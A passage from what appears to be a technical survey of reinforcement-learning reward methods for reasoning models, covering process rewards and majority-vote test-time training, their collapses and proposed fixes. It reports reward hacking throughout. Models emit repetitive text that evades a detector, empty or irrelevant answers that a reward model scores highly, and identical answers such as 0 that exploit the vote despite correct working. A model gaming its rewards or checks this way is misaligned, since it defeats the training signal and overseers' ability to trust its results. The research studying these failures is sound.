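For maths, Cui and colleagues follow other researchers in calling an exact match with the known answer "unhackable". The policy can't alter the answer key, but the match checks only the end of the response, so a bad response can still pass. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with both a verifier and a separate PRM. At step 361, the model began to produce long, highly repetitive responses with correct final answers, which the verifier passed, and by step 365 training had collapsed. The researchers tried giving such responses no reward, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways that their repetition detector missed. They had doubled the weight of the process rewards in this run, which may have contributed to the repetition, so the verifier was probably not the only cause.

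### Whether summing step rewards is a mistake

Cheng and colleagues mainly criticize the usual practice of crediting each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. If a response has two steps of general planning that score 0.9 each, followed by a wrong calculation that scores −0.5, the sums from each step onward are 1.3, 0.4 and −0.5. Training then encourages the planning and discourages the attempt to calculate, so a policy can end up planning without solving anything.

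Their method, PURE, credits each step with the lowest reward still to come, and gives nothing to steps after the worst one. All three steps in the example then get −0.5. With summed rewards, training collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 the model's average on five maths benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%. With PURE, the average rose to 49.3% without an answer key. Reward hacking still set in at training step 270, when the model began to produce empty responses or irrelevant ones such as "Happy Birthday". The PRM scored these highly because its score for each step doesn't depend on whether anything follows.

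These experiments differ from PRIME in ways that weaken them as evidence against it. Their PRM was trained on human step labels and then kept fixed, whereas PRIME updates its PRM and uses a verifier on every problem. PRIME's implicit rewards are changes in a running total, so they add up to the PRM's score for the whole response. Adding up separate correctness scores for each step can reward a response just for having more steps.

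The same experiments suggest that a model can reach nearly the same accuracy as PRIME without step rewards. On the five maths benchmarks, Cheng and colleagues list Eurus-2-7B-PRIME at 48.9%, while two models trained from the same base with outcome rewards alone scored 48.0% and 48.3%, using only about 8,000 problems. The training data and procedures differed, and PRIME was also learning to code, so these scores don't invalidate its lead in its own controlled comparison. PURE's step rewards, like PRIME's, did make learning faster, matching the accuracy of outcome-only rewards in about 30% of the training steps.

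Cheng and colleagues got their best result, 53.3%, by adding answer keys for a tenth of the problems to the PRM's rewards. Nearly all of its five-point lead over outcome rewards alone comes from one benchmark, where it scored 82.5% compared with 60.0%. The averages on the other four benchmarks differ by less than a point. The stability benefit is more convincing, since this run avoided the collapse into empty responses.

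### Longer tasks without a simple right answer

A web agent may take many actions before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded, so it has more to gain from step rewards than a model solving a short maths problem. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapt the implicit PRM to such tasks with a method called iStar. They argue that PRIME's rewards for single tokens are too fine-grained for long interactions and make training unstable. iStar gives one reward for each action together with the reasoning before it, and uses a recent copy of the policy as the reference model.

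They also object that PRIME's cross-entropy loss works only with binary outcomes. This is slightly overstated, because the formula accepts any score between 0 and 1, and PRIME's coding rewards are fractions. But the loss does need a score on a fixed scale, whereas iStar learns from pairs of attempts and needs to know only which went better.

On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the success rate was 80.1% with a common outcome-only method, 81.5% with PRIME and 86.5% with iStar. PRIME's lead over the outcome-only method is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. In a separate test with a single run per method, giving iStar's rewards per token instead of per action reduced its success rate from 89.1% to 82.0%, which supports the argument about scale.

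Liu and colleagues also tried iStar on SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social conversations in which each participant has private goals. In hard scenarios, scores rose by 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, or about 2% and 7%, though they report these gains as 14% and 48%. GPT-4o graded the conversations because they have no answer key. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes an alternative called StepAgent, which infers step rewards from expert demonstrations. It needs no explicit reward function, but someone has to supply the demonstrations.

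## Rewards from a model's own majority vote

PRIME still needs answer keys or tests to mark its rollouts. In April 2025, Ding's group tried to do without them using test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a policy on the same questions it will be tested on, with the answers withheld.

### How a wrong vote can still give correct rewards

For each question, the policy writes 64 responses. A program extracts the final answers, takes the most common one as the label, and gives a reward of 1 to every response that matches it and 0 to the rest. To save computation, the update uses only 32 of the 64 responses. The policy then trains on the same questions again, with a new vote on each pass. Zuo and colleagues used 10 passes for the 500 problems of MATH-500 and 80 for the 30 questions of AIME 2024, a hard competition for American high-school students.

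The label is often wrong. Suppose the right answer is 5 and eight responses end as follows:

| Final answer | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward using the true answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The vote picks 7, yet the four of the eight rollouts that answered 2, 3, 4 and 9 still get the correct reward. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and use it to explain why TTRL works on hard questions. When they began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were, because the model's wrong answers were so scattered.

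The 92% reward accuracy overstates how useful the rewards are for training. The model answered correctly only about 13% of the time, so giving every response a 0 would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. In the example, all four correct rewards are also zeros. The average reward is 3/8, so the update makes the 7s more probable (an advantage of +0.625 each) and the correct 5 less probable (−0.375). Lucky hits therefore limit the harm from a wrong label without moving the policy toward the right answer.

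### Large gains on small tests

The table gives the percentage of single responses that were correct before and after TTRL. AMC is an easier competition than AIME, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
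| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B | 51.7 → 69.2 | 81.6 → 88.9 | 89.6 → 90.9 | – |

In the best-known result, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 27 points on AIME, or about eight more of the 30 questions. The same model got slightly worse on GPQA, and the Llama and Mistral models in the table gained much less on AIME or nothing at all. On MATH-500, training on the majority vote worked almost as well as training on the true answers. Training on one benchmark also improved scores on the others, so the model had not just memorised its own votes.

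More surprisingly, single responses after training beat the majority vote before it. He and colleagues report that a vote among 1,024 responses from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8% of the time, while single responses after TTRL were right 68.1% of the time. (They label the benchmark AIME 2024, but the scores after training match the AMC scores in the TTRL paper, so it was probably AMC.)

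Some of the improvement probably had little to do with mathematics. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium ones. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, not far below the limit of 3,072. A model that does worse on easy problems is probably failing for reasons other than mathematical difficulty, such as producing long responses without a readable answer. After training on the easiest problems, it solved 71.2% of them in an average of 624 tokens.

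Zuo and colleagues also report that runs on AIME failed when the temperature or batch size was poorly chosen, and that the policy's answers in those runs stayed highly random throughout. TTRL helped less when the model had less prior knowledge. The gain on MATH-500 fell from 45 points on the easiest level to 17 on the hardest.

These experiments could not have confirmed Zuo and colleagues' claim that TTRL enables "unbounded lifelong learning on large-scale datasets". Their largest benchmark has 500 questions, and they list training on massive datasets as future work.

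### Whether the gains are peculiar to Qwen

Many training methods may look good when tested on Qwen models. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites earlier findings that these models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, and that contamination can account for some reported gains. An experiment by He and colleagues raises a similar doubt. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 32 problems for which its majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps none of the labels were right, but the model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC still rose, so correct labels can't explain the gain.

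Contamination is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used TTRL to raise Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the 2025 AIME from 6.1% to 17.4%. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, months before that exam, so the model could not have seen the questions in its original training. TTRL also raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 from 40.3% to 57.4%, but on the 2025 AIME, training collapsed for both the Llama model and the smallest Qwen model.

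The vote also contains information that a random reward lacks. Wilson and colleagues compared the directions in which different rewards would move a model's parameters. On five Qwen and Llama models, the average direction was almost exactly the same for majority-vote rewards as for true rewards, while random rewards had no consistent direction. This is good evidence that TTRL does more than random rewards would, but it doesn't show how many of the 27 points on AIME a random reward would also have produced. A run with random rewards on the same questions would help to answer that, but the main TTRL comparisons don't include one.

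### The sharpening theorem

In 2026, He and colleagues explained mathematically what a majority-vote reward does to a single question. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives its favoured answer. If training fully optimised the reward from one vote, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the current policy, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

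With $p = 0.4$ and $\beta = 1$, this gives $1.087 / (1.087 + 0.6) = 0.64$. Repeating the calculation gives 0.83 and then 0.93. The formula does not depend on whether the favoured answer is right, so a wrong answer would gain probability just as quickly.

This is called sharpening, because the policy concentrates its probability on an answer it already favoured. Real updates go only part of the way to $p'$, and the group's default experiments leave out the penalty, so the formula predicts the direction of training better than its speed. The theorem states that $p$ approaches 1 if every update raises it and the majority answer never changes. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) already contained a similar proposition and a warning that reward hacking follows when the favoured answer is wrong.

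To see whether training corrects mistakes or only reinforces preferences, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on only two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model just became more confident. The reward was the model's confidence in its own response, not a vote, so the test supports the general idea of sharpening more than it supports the theorem about voting.

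### Rising rewards and falling accuracy

The researchers then trained the same model on about 17,000 competition problems from the DAPO dataset, once with majority-vote rewards and once with true answers. At first the two runs did about equally well on other tests. Later, in the majority-vote run, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied the temperature, the batch size, the number of rollouts and the penalty, then combined the most stable settings. Training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

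Other intrinsic rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding a response for its overall probability led to very short responses, because every extra token lowers the probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. The group also found that the timing of collapse can indicate how much a model gains from ordinary training on true answers. Models that gained more had a later Model Collapse Step, the point at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards are correct.

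Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had described this collapse in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, a month after TTRL appeared. Their Qwen2.5-Math-7B peaked after 400 to 600 steps on DAPO, then began to write nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. They point out that this policy is optimal under a majority-vote reward, because identical answers always agree. The policy exploited the vote itself, although Zuo and colleagues had suggested that majority voting reduces reward hacking.

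*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from science questions. Asked to prepare a sugar solution, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the correct formula. All the rollouts gave the same answer, so they all received the full reward. Training had taught the model not to report results it could still work out.

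Collapse is more likely with a larger training set. In 600-step runs, He and colleagues found no collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but consistent collapse with 512 or more. They suggest that a small set changes the policy only locally. Shafayat and colleagues, who saw no collapse on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, explain that once all the rollouts for a question agree, their rewards are equal and their advantages are zero, so training on that question stops. A large dataset keeps supplying questions on which the rollouts still disagree.

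This helps explain why the original TTRL experiments looked so stable. AIME 2024 is well within the safe range. MATH-500 is almost as large as the sets on which training collapsed, but TTRL went through it only 10 times, compared with about 37 times for the 512-problem set.

### Where the theorem stops applying

The theorem's assumption that the majority answer never changes doesn't fit these results. If it held for every question, the vote's accuracy on the training questions would stay constant, but Zuo and colleagues saw it rise on AMC. In the sucrose example, accuracy must have fallen at some point, when 0 replaced the model's previous majority answer. The theorem predicts that a policy will settle on its initial majority answer to each question, a much milder failure than answering 0 to everything.

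He and colleagues checked the assumption on four problems, training on each alone with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% within 50 steps. This is a reasonable test of the theorem for one problem, but TTRL trains on many problems at once, and an update for one also changes the policy's answers to the others.

Their own experiments contain evidence of this. They trained on six problems, one at a time, for which the most confident response was usually wrong. Each time, the answers to two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. Those two were favourable choices, since their answers were also the ones that had become correct in the earlier test of 25, but the result shows that learning can carry over even from bad labels.

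Wilson and colleagues found that, at typical batch sizes, a question's own rewards account for less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on that question. The rest comes from other questions in the batch. Correct rewards tend to push the parameters in a common direction, while wrong labels push in unrelated directions and largely cancel out. The effect of errors therefore depends on whether they resemble one another. When the researchers reversed 20% of the true rewards at random, the average direction of the update stayed the same. When they reversed the same share according to response length, the average update's cosine similarity with the true direction fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

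They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority-vote rewards and tested it on the hardest MATH-500 problems, which were not in its training set. Of the 66 problems whose majority answer was wrong at the start, 13 had a correct one after 20 training steps, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. This could explain how a model trained with TTRL becomes more accurate than its initial majority vote.

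The improvement was still mostly sharpening. On all of MATH-500, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of single responses by 23.7 points, compared with 26.2 for training on true answers. But it raised the accuracy of a 64-response vote by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9. The runs also ended after 20 steps, long before the collapses that other researchers saw. A habit of answering 0 to every question would not cancel out, because the error is the same across questions. Learning that carries over between problems may therefore explain both the early rise and the later collapse, though nobody has yet taken these measurements throughout a single run that shows both.

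### Repairs to the vote

The simplest fix is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at about the same step on several tests, so they could choose a stopping point using known answers to only 1% of the DAPO problems. They also tried training on only the third of the problems with the strongest initial majorities, which requires no labels. This prevented reward hacking for three passes through the data and performed nearly as well as training on the full dataset with true answers.

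A third option is to take all the votes from the original model and keep them fixed, so that the policy can't change its own labels. Shafayat and colleagues found this more stable than taking new votes during training, and about as accurate. But Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels reproduced much less of the update that true answers would give. The results may differ because Shafayat and colleagues trained for far longer, and stability matters more in longer training.

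*Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a method that compares votes across rephrased versions of a question. On three Qwen models, its voting accuracy stayed stable while that of ordinary majority voting fell sharply. But when Wang and colleagues tried an earlier version of the method in 30 combinations of model and benchmark, it collapsed in three, the same number as TTRL.

Wang and colleagues also explain why more samples can't fix a wrong majority. If there are two possible answers and the policy gives the right one 40% of the time, a single response is wrong 60% of the time, a vote among three is wrong 65% of the time, and a vote among 101 is wrong about 98% of the time. More samples make the vote settle more consistently on the wrong answer. Without outside information, nobody can tell this case from one where the majority is reliable.

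Their repair, PC-Dr.DPO, therefore deals only with unstable votes. It trains on pairs of responses, makes more cautious updates when the vote is close, and saves responses once a question has become unanimous. If a later vote contradicts the saved answer, the policy trains on the saved responses instead. The clearest benefit came on the largest test, 1,351 maths questions from a benchmark called MMLU-Pro:

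| Model | Before | TTRL | PC-Dr.DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 39.5% | 10.9% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 53.6% | 46.0% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.4% | 76.1% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 55.2% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.5% | collapsed | 45.8% |

The method matched or beat the best alternative in 24 of the 30 combinations, although every method collapsed in two of these. The saved responses also preserve a wrong answer if the policy gave it in every sample.

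*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Huang and Li, 2026) gives partial credit to minority answers. An answer gets a larger reward if it is common and the model wrote it with little uncertainty, and rare but confident answers get a bonus. In the earlier example, the lone 5 would get some reward instead of none. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 19.8%, compared with 15.8% under TTRL. The gain is just over one question out of 30, and the researchers tested only two models, both from the Qwen family. The method still relies on the model's confidence, so it can't help much when the model is confidently wrong.

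*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from running code to the majority vote. A language model turns the reasoning in each response into a short Python program and runs it. If the result matches the response's answer, that response gets extra votes. This raised the same model to 20.8% on AIME 2024, and on MATH-500 the advantage over TTRL grew with difficulty. The program catches arithmetic errors, but it could repeat a misreading of the question and so confirm a wrong answer.

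### Rewards from outside the model

Ding and colleagues conclude that external rewards are more promising. Some of these come from unlabelled text, such as a reward for correctly predicting what comes next. Others rely on tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. Unlike a majority vote, which changes with the policy, a proof checker does not become less reliable as the policy improves. They cite Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which trained on millions of formalised maths problems with rewards from a proof checker.

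Their own experiment is much smaller. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 Countdown puzzles, in which a player must combine given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. After the model wrote a solution, they prompted it again to check whether the solution used the right numbers and reached the target, and they used its verdict as the reward.

Both models reached higher accuracy than with a reward based on their own confidence. Around step 200, the reward's accuracy fell as the policy began to exploit the checker, but then recovered and stayed above 0.5, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. This version worked with either of two checking prompts, but the base model worked with only one.

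This is weak evidence for external rewards in general. Countdown is a toy task, the models are small, and the reward accuracy was only somewhat above 0.5, so many of its verdicts could be wrong. The experiment compared self-verification with a confidence reward that had already done badly in the group's earlier tests, not with majority voting. Most importantly, the model checked its own answers. A few lines of code can check a Countdown solution perfectly, but the researchers used such code to measure accuracy, not to compute the self-verification reward. The experiment therefore shows that a model can sometimes learn from its own checking when checking is easy. The stronger claim, that outside checks let a model keep improving through training without limit, rests mainly on systems such as AlphaProof, for which people had to build the proof checker and supply problems it could read.
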